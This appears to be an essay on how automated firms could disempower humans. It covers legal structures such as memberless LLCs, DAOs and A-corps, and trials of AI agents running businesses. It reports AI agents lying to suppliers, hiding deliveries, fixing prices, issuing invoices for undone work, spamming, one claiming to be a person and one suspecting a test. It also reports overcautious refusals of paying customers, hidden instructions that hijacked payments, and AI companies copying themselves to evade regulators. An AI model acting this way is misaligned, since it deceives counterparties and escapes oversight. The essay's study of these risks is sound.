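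People without wages would also have less protection if something went wrong. Someone with a job can lose $100,000 in savings and still buy food next month, but someone living entirely on those savings can't. Duvenaud said he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't collect a small rent forever. A small rent on an enormous economy could make everybody comfortable, so the case for absolute disempowerment depends on that rent stopping or on land and energy prices rising faster than it does.

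### Aristocrats and retirees

Barnett thinks people could do well even if they lose their dominance. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compared humans to the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution although individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off. Trade can benefit both sides, and he sees no reason why it couldn't benefit both humans and AI systems with different goals. He also thinks the AI systems' interests may deserve moral weight.

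Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people could sell if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have land, businesses and investments, and compared them to retirees who live comfortably without working. His reply assumes, like Davidson's, that the law will continue to protect what people own. Turner asked how human law could bind superintelligent AI, and whether AI systems would end up owning everything if they earned higher returns.

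Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson from the aristocrats, who owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer. A commenter on Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replied that the aristocracy was never a single class with a single interest, and that an aristocrat who invested in railways could do very well.

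The comparison is weak evidence for either side. Cheap imported grain cut the rents of many English landowners in the late nineteenth century, whereas an expanding machine economy would make land scarcer and its owners richer. Factories also needed human workers and customers, so the aristocrats' tenants could leave for factory jobs. In the AI scenario, someone who owns nothing would be much worse off than either the aristocrat or the tenant.

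Restrepo explains why comparative advantage wouldn't preserve labour's share of income, though economists sometimes argue that it would keep people without property in work. Comparative advantage is the principle that two countries gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. If AI made machine parts and people inspected them, the supply of parts would grow while the number of inspectors stayed the same, so the economy would have to automate inspection as well to keep growing. People could still inspect parts, but no firm would pay them more than the cost of the computing they saved.

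The most a worker can earn depends on how much it would cost to automate the job. If the computing needed to replace an hour of bookkeeping costs $50, a bookkeeper can earn up to $50 an hour, but if it costs 2 cents, the limit is 2 cents. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay from February 2026, Kulveit argues that comparative advantage can still hold while the price of labour falls to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. A firm might then not hire people at all, because dealing with someone so slow would cost more than their work was worth.

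### Can governments redistribute the money?

Davidson's fallback argument is that governments could tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. But governments might not stay able or willing to do this.

Reinvestment makes it harder to collect the tax. An automated battery maker might earn $100 million and spend it all on equipment from an automated robot maker. If the law lets companies deduct new equipment at once, the battery maker has no taxable profit, so a 50 percent tax raises nothing. The robot maker can do the same with its own income. A yearly tax on the capital itself would still raise money, although companies could move the capital abroad. Trammell and Patel regard a global progressive tax on capital as almost the only check on inequality under full automation, but getting every country to agree to one would be very hard.

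Growiec and colleagues compare a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital. The shares grow with the economy automatically, while politicians have to keep raising the payment. But people must not be able to sell or accumulate the shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Davidson suggests a similar scheme, in which the state gives people money that they must invest, and they can spend only the yearly returns. Both capital schemes would make people less dependent on each year's budget, but people would still need courts to enforce their claims.

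Kulveit's main answer is that all of this requires more of the state just as the state needs its citizens less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares governments funded by AI to oil states that have little reason to look after their people. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries have used oil money to give their citizens public services and government jobs, which suggests that a state can support people whose labour it doesn't need. But those citizens have much less political power than citizens of most rich democracies, and humans still run both governments.

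Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. People who see their jobs disappearing will presumably strike, vote and campaign long before they are powerless. This is a good objection to any account in which society slides towards disaster without resisting. It is strongest early on, for example while a port still needs its crane operators. If the operators use that leverage to win a permanent share of the port's capital, they will still have an income after the cranes are automated, but if they win only a few more years of employment, they will have to bargain again later, when a strike can no longer stop the port.

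## Companies without human owners or managers in law

A permanent share of a port's capital protects a former crane operator only if she can enforce the rights that come with it. US law may not require every chain of shareholders to end in people, though chains usually do. Alexander assumed that they always do, and called those people "stockholders of last resort".

### What owners can make a company do

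A company can own a warehouse, sign a contract, and sue or be sued in its own name. If it buys a truck, the truck belongs to the company and not to its shareholders. If it can't pay for the truck, the seller normally can't make the shareholders pay, a rule called limited liability.

In a US corporation, shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers, who hire everyone else. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered in Delaware, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The state requires directors to be human beings, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026), but software could still do all the work below the board and write the documents that the directors approve.

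Shareholders who dislike what the corporation does can elect different directors, sue directors who breach their duties, or sell their shares, but they can't give orders to its employees. A majority can also install a board that winds the company up and pays shareholders what remains after its debts are settled.

A limited liability company (LLC) is much more flexible. It needs no board, and its owners, called members, can write almost any rules they like into a private contract, the operating agreement. The agreement can leave decisions to software, but as long as the LLC has members, they can normally change the agreement.

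### An LLC with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to create an LLC with no members (owners) in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Suppose a programmer has written software that buys and resells cloud storage. She forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act on the software's output, and transfers the software and its servers to the company. She then resigns as a member, which leaves the software running a company that has no owner.

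More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act that, by default, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) explains that the operating agreement can change or remove this limit. New York's default is 180 days, which the agreement can also change, and Virginia sets no default limit. A dissolved company still exists while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

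Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that a New York company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC, because state law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern (2019) replies more convincingly in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law sets out when a company without members may continue.

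Scherer objects more broadly that courts would find the result absurd. Legislators allowed memberless companies for more ordinary purposes, such as letting someone set up a company before its owners are known. Bayern answers with the example of a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot lives there. A court would have no fair way to undo the sale, and it isn't clear that the neighbours have any claim. The example shows that a court would find the case awkward, but the court could still leave the sale alone and order somebody to wind the company up.

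If one state's courts accepted the technique, it would probably work elsewhere, because states generally leave a company's internal government to the law of the state where it registered. Bayern also offers ways to get the same result if courts insist on members. Two LLCs can own each other. Or a founder can recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no, though 11 would be enough to block it. The company would then have human owners, but they would have almost no power over it.

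A memberless company would still have to obey the law, and a state could sue it or seek to dissolve it. If it ignored a lawsuit it would lose by default, so its software would need to be able to hire a lawyer. Other people could not simply claim its assets. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes how property law can reassign abandoned things when nobody can trace their owner. Such rules might cover a robot that wandered off by itself, but a robot that belongs to an LLC still has the LLC as its owner.

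Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thinks such companies would do best at crime, since nobody could imprison them. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that governments could hardly regulate them either, because most US states register companies for a fee without asking who controls them, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. This is a serious worry about fraud and money laundering. Such companies are less obviously a route to a large automated economy, because the founder has to give away everything she puts in, and few people would give away something as expensive as a steelworks. A memberless company would probably start small and have to grow by reinvesting, like the patient charity in the steel and robot example.

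### Decentralised autonomous organisations

The decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) in Critch's last story have real counterparts. Most real DAOs run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and people who hold a DAO's tokens vote on what it does.

The best-known real example, The DAO, was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, and its token holders were to vote on which projects to fund. In June somebody exploited a flaw in the code and moved about a third of the ether into their own account. The fund had no directors who could ask a bank to freeze the money.

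However, the code stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the ledger's software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could claim refunds. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted it, but a minority carried on with the old ledger.

The investors' voting rights were useless, but they got their money back because people controlled the computers running the ledger, which meant that physical closure had failed. The rescue would have been much harder if automated firms had owned those computers, or if half the world's trade had depended on leaving the ledger alone.

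A DAO that doesn't register as a company can expose its members to more liability than shareholders face. In Sarcuni v. bZx DAO (2023), a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, as PYMNTS reports in *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Partners in such a partnership are personally liable for its debts. Wyoming and Tennessee let DAOs register, and Wyoming treats them as a kind of LLC. Vermont lets an LLC govern itself wholly or partly through blockchain software.

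These laws make it easier to replace managers with code, but they don't by themselves remove the owners. Token holders can still vote to change how a DAO operates, if the code lets them and enough of them take part. A DAO would lose its human owners only if software came to hold the tokens.

### A corporation for AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose companies that AI agents run and people own. They start from the problem of identifying which AI did something. In their example, someone lets an AI agent improve the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems. Three months later the FBI calls, because one of them used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest admits responsibility.

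Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. A public registry would record its human owner, and an AI manager would hold a secret digital key. The law would treat anything signed with the key as the company's act, and the manager could issue weaker keys to other agents, for example one that allows purchases of up to $100. A victim could then sue the company and trace its owner. The owner would normally have limited liability, although courts could hold the owner personally liable in cases such as fraud. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to require agents to use A-corps when they deal with the public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

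The company would also give the AI something to lose. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, had already argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly because these rights would make people safer. For this to work, an AI only has to pursue goals that need money or computing power, and it doesn't have to be conscious.

Suppose a fraud would bring an AI $3 million, with a 50% chance that a court discovers it and takes the money back. If the AI has nothing else, the fraud is worth $1.5 million to it on average. If the court can also seize $10 million from the AI's company, the fraud costs it $3.5 million on average. An AI that can get what it wants through lawful trade also has less reason to rebel, and companies that profit from trade have a reason to help stop an AI that rebels.

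Part of the case against is that AI systems are easy to copy. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagine thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs. When a regulator pursues one, the others challenge the case in court, take over its assets and set up new companies to hold them (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). If the AI in the example can put all but $1 million out of reach, the fraud is again worth $1 million to it. A-corps would make this harder, because the registry could link sister companies to the same human owner.

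*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) opposes banning AI personhood outright but acknowledges that property rights could also help an AI gather wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. In Korinek's model, people survive if machines have no property rights, so granting those rights would remove that protection.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the charge that A-corps would speed up disempowerment. They argue that without A-corps, there is a good chance the profits from automation will go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This tax might do less harm than a tax on people, since an AI may not value leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let them grow only as they prove trustworthy.

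This answer assumes that governments will remain able and willing to do these things, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A footnote gives a better answer. If an A-corp's AI has goals of its own, the human owner can exercise the strongest form of control by taking all the assets as dividends and closing the company.

An owner's power to take everything at any time weakens the argument from incentives, because it leaves the AI with little to lose by misbehaving. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner might let a successful AI spend some of the company's money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. A more secure salary is a better incentive but leaves the owner with less control. A small salary may well be worth that loss of control, but a secure right to most of the profits would leave the owner in charge in name only.

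### What legislators have done

Delaware has drafted a law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", whose legal manager could be an AI agent. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, in a state-supervised trial (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). It would still need one human (Cawley 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*). Under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies give regulators, so outsiders might learn little from the trial. A legislative subcommittee has cleared the draft, but by mid-November nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the plan (TechSpot 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*).

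Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a bill in May 2026 for "non-human corporations", which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them. He compares limited liability for AI to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, although some might not have any.

Other legislators oppose legal personhood for AI. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned it, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The four state laws do little to restrict automated firms, because the company is the legal person and the AI only runs it.

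Bills in Ohio and Missouri address AI-run companies more directly. Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from serving as officers or directors, and Missouri's would also stop them from owning property (Didonna 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Neither had become law by September. It is also unclear how they would apply to a company from a state that allows AI managers, a problem the forum post *ohio house bill 469* raises.

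Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The rule works well as long as there is somebody to sue.

### Owners who don't pay attention

Most large companies have human owners in law, but many of those owners have never looked at what their companies do. A saver may own shares through an index fund, which invests in every company on a list, and the fund's manager usually casts the shareholder votes.

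Suppose replacing the board of a $10 billion company would raise its value by 2 percent, but the campaign would cost $5 million. A saver with $5,000 in the company would gain $100, so she won't run the campaign. An index fund with 5 percent of the shares would gain $10 million for its savers. But if the fund's manager earns a yearly fee of 0.05 percent, the manager's income would rise by only $5,000 a year.

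Activist investors sometimes solve this problem by buying a large stake, persuading the funds to support them and making a profit when the shares rise. This gives owners real power over a badly run company, but much less over a profitable company that has stopped serving people, because investors don't make money by reducing its earnings.

Automation could weaken the owners further. If a fund lets software vote its shares, and the software supports any board whose profits are rising, then an automated company only has to keep its profits rising to retain the fund's support. The savers can move to another fund, but this makes no difference if that fund votes the same way. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) anticipated something similar inside companies, where useful software could make people complacent and end up in charge. Programmers might then be the only people with real influence, and company law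 barely covers them.

Passive ownership therefore matters more for loss of owner control than memberless companies do. It already covers an enormous amount of wealth, and it doesn't require anyone to give up their shares or find a legal loophole. It is also easier to reverse. If an automated company poisoned a river, shareholders who had ignored the company for years could still vote out the board, provided the company still obeyed its board. A memberless company has no shareholders to do this, so only the state could step in. Memberless companies would matter most if passive owners had already let automated firms grow large, and those firms then began to move assets into companies that nobody owned.

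Hoel and Aguirre propose a rule that would address both problems by requiring every company to name a person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year and accepted the job at 10,000 companies could give each of them 12 minutes a year.

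## Trials in which AI runs shops and AI agents trade with each other

Delaware's draft law would allow an AI agent to manage a company. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI systems run businesses by giving them vending machines, a café, an iPhone app and a series of small websites. These trials mostly measure competence, which is taken for granted in stories about automated firms. They provide much less evidence on whether such firms could supply each other (physical closure), survive on sales to each other (demand closure) or escape their owners' control (loss of owner control).

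### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over the office chat system. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

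The shop lost money. When someone offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell for $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, though nearly all its customers worked there. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March, it also said it was a person and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer.

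The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, when there were machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Part of the improvement came from running Claudius on newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Anthropic considered these compulsory checks among the most useful changes.

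Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Sometimes the two agents chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This matters for Alexander's worry about a hundred layers of software between a company and its owners, because an owner who has one AI system supervise another gets much less protection than she might expect if both tend to make the same mistakes.

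The people running the project could step in at any time, and sometimes they had to. Claudius and Cash were about to agree to a forward contract for onions when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another time, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, though nobody had shown it the votes, and the overseers had to take the job back. At this level of ability, AI agents seem more likely to let a persuasive customer take control of a company than to take control themselves.

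Project Vend was far from either kind of closure. Claudius couldn't pay for anything without asking a human, and people stocked every item and bought everything it sold.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs had started with simulations, which are cheaper and easier to repeat. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, but its results varied widely between runs. In one run, it decided to close the business, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

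Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. A model again starts with $500 and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stores their deliveries and restocks the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. If the model can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so forgetting an agreement can hurt the model's results months later.

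Scores have risen fast. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest balance in mid-November 2026, at $16,484.

These balances leave out the cost of the AI. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives that cost for three models, so it can be subtracted from their balances, along with the $500 they started with.

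| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Gain after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from about $1,090 to about $380. All three models would still make a profit, and the AI is only a small part of their expenses.

Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Andon's trend line for the leading models rises by $822 a month, and at that rate they would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But nobody seems to have actually earned that much. Few real owners would put that much effort into a single vending machine, and an AI manager only has to do better than whoever would otherwise run it, at a lower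 cost.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, with $9,628. It had read the paper describing the benchmark and remembered that each product has a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and an exam question when a customer complained. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon thinks this caution only partly explains the result, since the model also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things. The model's suspicion still casts some doubt on the test, because a model that thinks its suppliers are fictional may behave quite differently with real ones.

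Because the benchmark simulates both the suppliers and the customers, it tests competence and none of the three conditions.

### Real businesses in 2025 and 2026

By August 2025, AI agents were running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. They could also ask Andon's staff to help with ordering and restocking for a fee, so the businesses had to buy human labour as well as stock.

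Andon then gave its agents larger premises. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna ran a new shop and interviewed and hired its staff. In Stockholm, Andon signed the lease on a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it, while human baristas made the coffee. Two weeks in, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but by July the café had made a loss. In both places the AI replaced the manager and the rest of the business stayed as it was, much as in the early stages of Critch's production web.

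Online businesses involve less physical work, so an agent can do more of the job. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had $350, its own computer, unlimited use of the model and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. It improved the code but couldn't find a way to reach customers. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left. Bottleneck put the total loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

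Bottleneck then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it. The model then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and spammed them. Most of the agents chose to sleep for more than half of the three days, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

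Andon Labs ran the largest such trial, which finished in early December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, which ruled out most of what Bottleneck's agents had tried. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all 15 businesses.

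| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won by doing little. It spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. It also filed 21 requests for human help, which the trial was supposed to exclude. Fable mostly sold printed funeral programmes and the energy reports that builders need for permits. Neon got further without help than the others, though it twice entered a false date of birth on a sign-up form.

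Fable spent roughly $1,710 across its five businesses and made $698 of sales, but it would have nearly broken even if it had turned clicks into sales at the rate of a typical business run by people. All of its sales came through Google ads, and 1.7 percent of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business. At 4 percent, with the same clicks and costs, Fable would have made about $1,640 of sales and lost only around $70. Three days is also a very short time for a new business to find customers, and most human founders would have lost money too.

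Andon's figures leave out the cost of running the models. Bottleneck's seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in three days, or $133 per agent per day. If Andon's agents used computing at the same rate, their average loss would be about $610 instead of $183.

Fable finished well behind an earlier version of Astra in the simulation but was the only model that sold steadily in the real world. An agent running a vending machine on a busy street already has customers and mainly has to buy well and set sensible prices, while one running a new website has to find customers, which nearly every agent in these trials failed to do. This difficulty would matter less in an economy of automated firms, where the buyer might be another agent looking through a list of suppliers. Alexander's steel and robot companies would hardly need to look for customers, since each has one known customer.

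### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices with rivals

Firms that depend on each other for business must be able to rely on each other, at least to some extent. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon's benchmark, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

The models make less money when they compete. In their four games together, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. When each ran alone, their averages added up to about $34,200, so sharing a location reduced the total by 22 percent.

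Agents could get that money back by agreeing not to compete, and several models have tried this. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. The newest models therefore behaved better than those of a few months earlier, at least where collusion requires an explicit agreement.

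Sellers can also keep prices high without agreeing to anything. Suppose two vending machines sell cola that costs $1 a can to stock, and each sells 50 cans a day at $2, for a daily profit of $50. If one drops its price to $1.80 and sells 90 cans, it makes $72 that day. The next day the other matches the price, and each sells 55 cans and makes $44. The price cut gained $22 once and costs $6 on every later day, so by the fifth day the seller is worse off than if it had kept its price at $2. Any seller that thinks a week ahead can work this out without contacting its rival.

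Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had pairs of GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and was told to maximise its own long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled well above the competitive level, and the agents wrote plans aimed at avoiding a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions added that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level.

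GPT-4 is very old by now, but the behaviour persists. The sellers in Anthropic's 2026 experiment matched each other's prices even without a private channel. Opus 5.5's refusals are decent evidence that training can stop a model from joining a cartel. They are weaker evidence that training can prevent tacit collusion, because an agent can keep its price high without anyone making it an offer that it could refuse.

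Relations with suppliers have improved less. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 per can when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon has caught lying to suppliers, also kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate deliveries. Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any of these three models, so a vending business evidently can do well without dishonesty.

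The simulated suppliers in these tests can't remember who cheated them or warn each other, but real automated firms could do both. If they couldn't, every steelmaker would have to check every robot maker's claims and count every delivery, and automated trade would lose some of the speed that Critch expects. These agents also lied on behalf of the business they were running, so their lies are not a sign that owners had lost control of them.

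### Agents on both sides of a market

In the vending trials, the AI always runs the shop. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, studies a market where the customers are AI agents too. The simulated market had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents representing restaurants and home-improvement contractors. A customer agent might need to find a restaurant that serves two particular dishes and has outdoor seating. It searches a directory, writes to some of the businesses, receives proposals and pays for one.

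Their measure of welfare is the value customers place on what they get minus what they pay, added up over all completed purchases. If a meal that meets every requirement is worth $40 to a customer and costs $25, it adds $15. If the agent buys a $20 meal that is worth nothing to the customer because it lacks one of the dishes, it subtracts $20. Unlike GDP, the measure counts only what the human customers want, so a market in which agents trade a lot without satisfying any customers would score badly.

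The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the directory showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to search for themselves. Giving them more businesses to choose from often lowered welfare, because most agents wrote to only a few.

All the models also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering something better. This is relevant to Critch's claim that automated companies will prefer to deal with each other because speed is an advantage. If buying agents take the first acceptable offer, a human-run supplier that answers in two days loses the order even when waiting would not have hurt the buyer. Firms could easily fix this, for example by making their agents wait for a fixed period and then compare all the offers, but they might not bother.

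Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat, with invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. None of this worked on Claude Sonnet 4, but some other models, including GPT-4o, could be made to send every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models are more than a year old and leading models have improved a great deal since, so the exact results are mostly of historical interest. The bias towards quick replies is probably the finding most worth retesting on current models.

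Anthropic tried something similar with real belongings in December 2025 and described it in *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine employees each got a budget of $100 and a Claude agent, which asked them what they wanted to sell or buy. The agents then posted the listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting their users again, and the users later met to hand over the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, or about $22 each. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better prices, and the people with the weaker one mostly didn't notice.

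That last result is about the closest any of these trials comes to loss of owner control. The owners could have withdrawn at any time, but they had no reason to because they had no sign that they were getting a bad deal. It's a mild version of what happens to the contented shareholder in Christiano's story. Otherwise, the market depended on people, who owned the goods, wanted them and carried them across the office. The agents produced nothing.

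### Have AI-run firms kept each other going?

No trial so far appears to have shown AI-run firms supplying one another for long without human support. In most trials, each business bought from human-run or simulated suppliers and sold to human or simulated consumers. The closest thing to trade between machines in Andon's December trial was probably advertising, where an AI agent decided what to spend and bought space through Google's automated auction. But Google is not an automated firm, and the ads were aimed at people.

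The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Someone could give 15 AI-run online businesses $1,000 each, forbid them to sell to people, and let them buy translations, designs and software from one another. They would all have to pay an outside company for computing, but would receive no money from outside. At Bottleneck's $133 a day each, their combined $15,000 would be gone in about a week, however much they traded. A cheaper model would make the money last longer, but it would still run out unless the group could make its own chips and electricity.

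Software businesses can already be both buyer and seller because they trade only files and services. An agent can order a piece of code, test it and pay for it within minutes (payment standards for agents are developing quickly), and it can order another if the code is bad. In mining, construction and chipmaking, people or machines have to move heavy or delicate objects for months to fill an order.

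Mining is much more automated than construction. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the mines, though people still maintain the trucks and repair the track. Construction lags because every site is different and changes from day to day. The industry employed more than eight million people in the United States in 2025.

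Chipmaking is highly automated but still depends heavily on people. Inside a modern plant, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines, and few workers need to be on the floor. Yet TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024. The most advanced plants also need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine has over 100,000 parts and needs human engineers to assemble, install and maintain it, so automating the last few jobs in the plant would not end the dependence on people.

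Robots are spreading. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Most of them repeat a known task in a factory designed around them, very often making cars or electronics. These counts don't show which steps machines still can't perform, and physical closure depends on those steps.

The Japanese company Fanuc comes closest to Alexander's second company. For years its robots have built other robots in a factory that can run for weeks without staff. This is half of Alexander's loop, but the factory still buys its steel, chips and electricity from outside, and people decide how many robots it makes.

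## Payment and commerce protocols for AI agents

In the Anthropic and Andon Labs trials, agents could pay only because people approved their purchases or set up bank accounts and cards for them. An economy of automated firms would need an easier way to pay. Several companies have published agent payment protocols, technical standards that let software agents pay or be paid. The protocols differ a lot in how much they involve people.

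### One cent for market data

A web server answers every request with a numbered code, such as 404 when it can't find a page. The code 402, "Payment Required", went almost unused for decades until the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that uses it, in May 2025.

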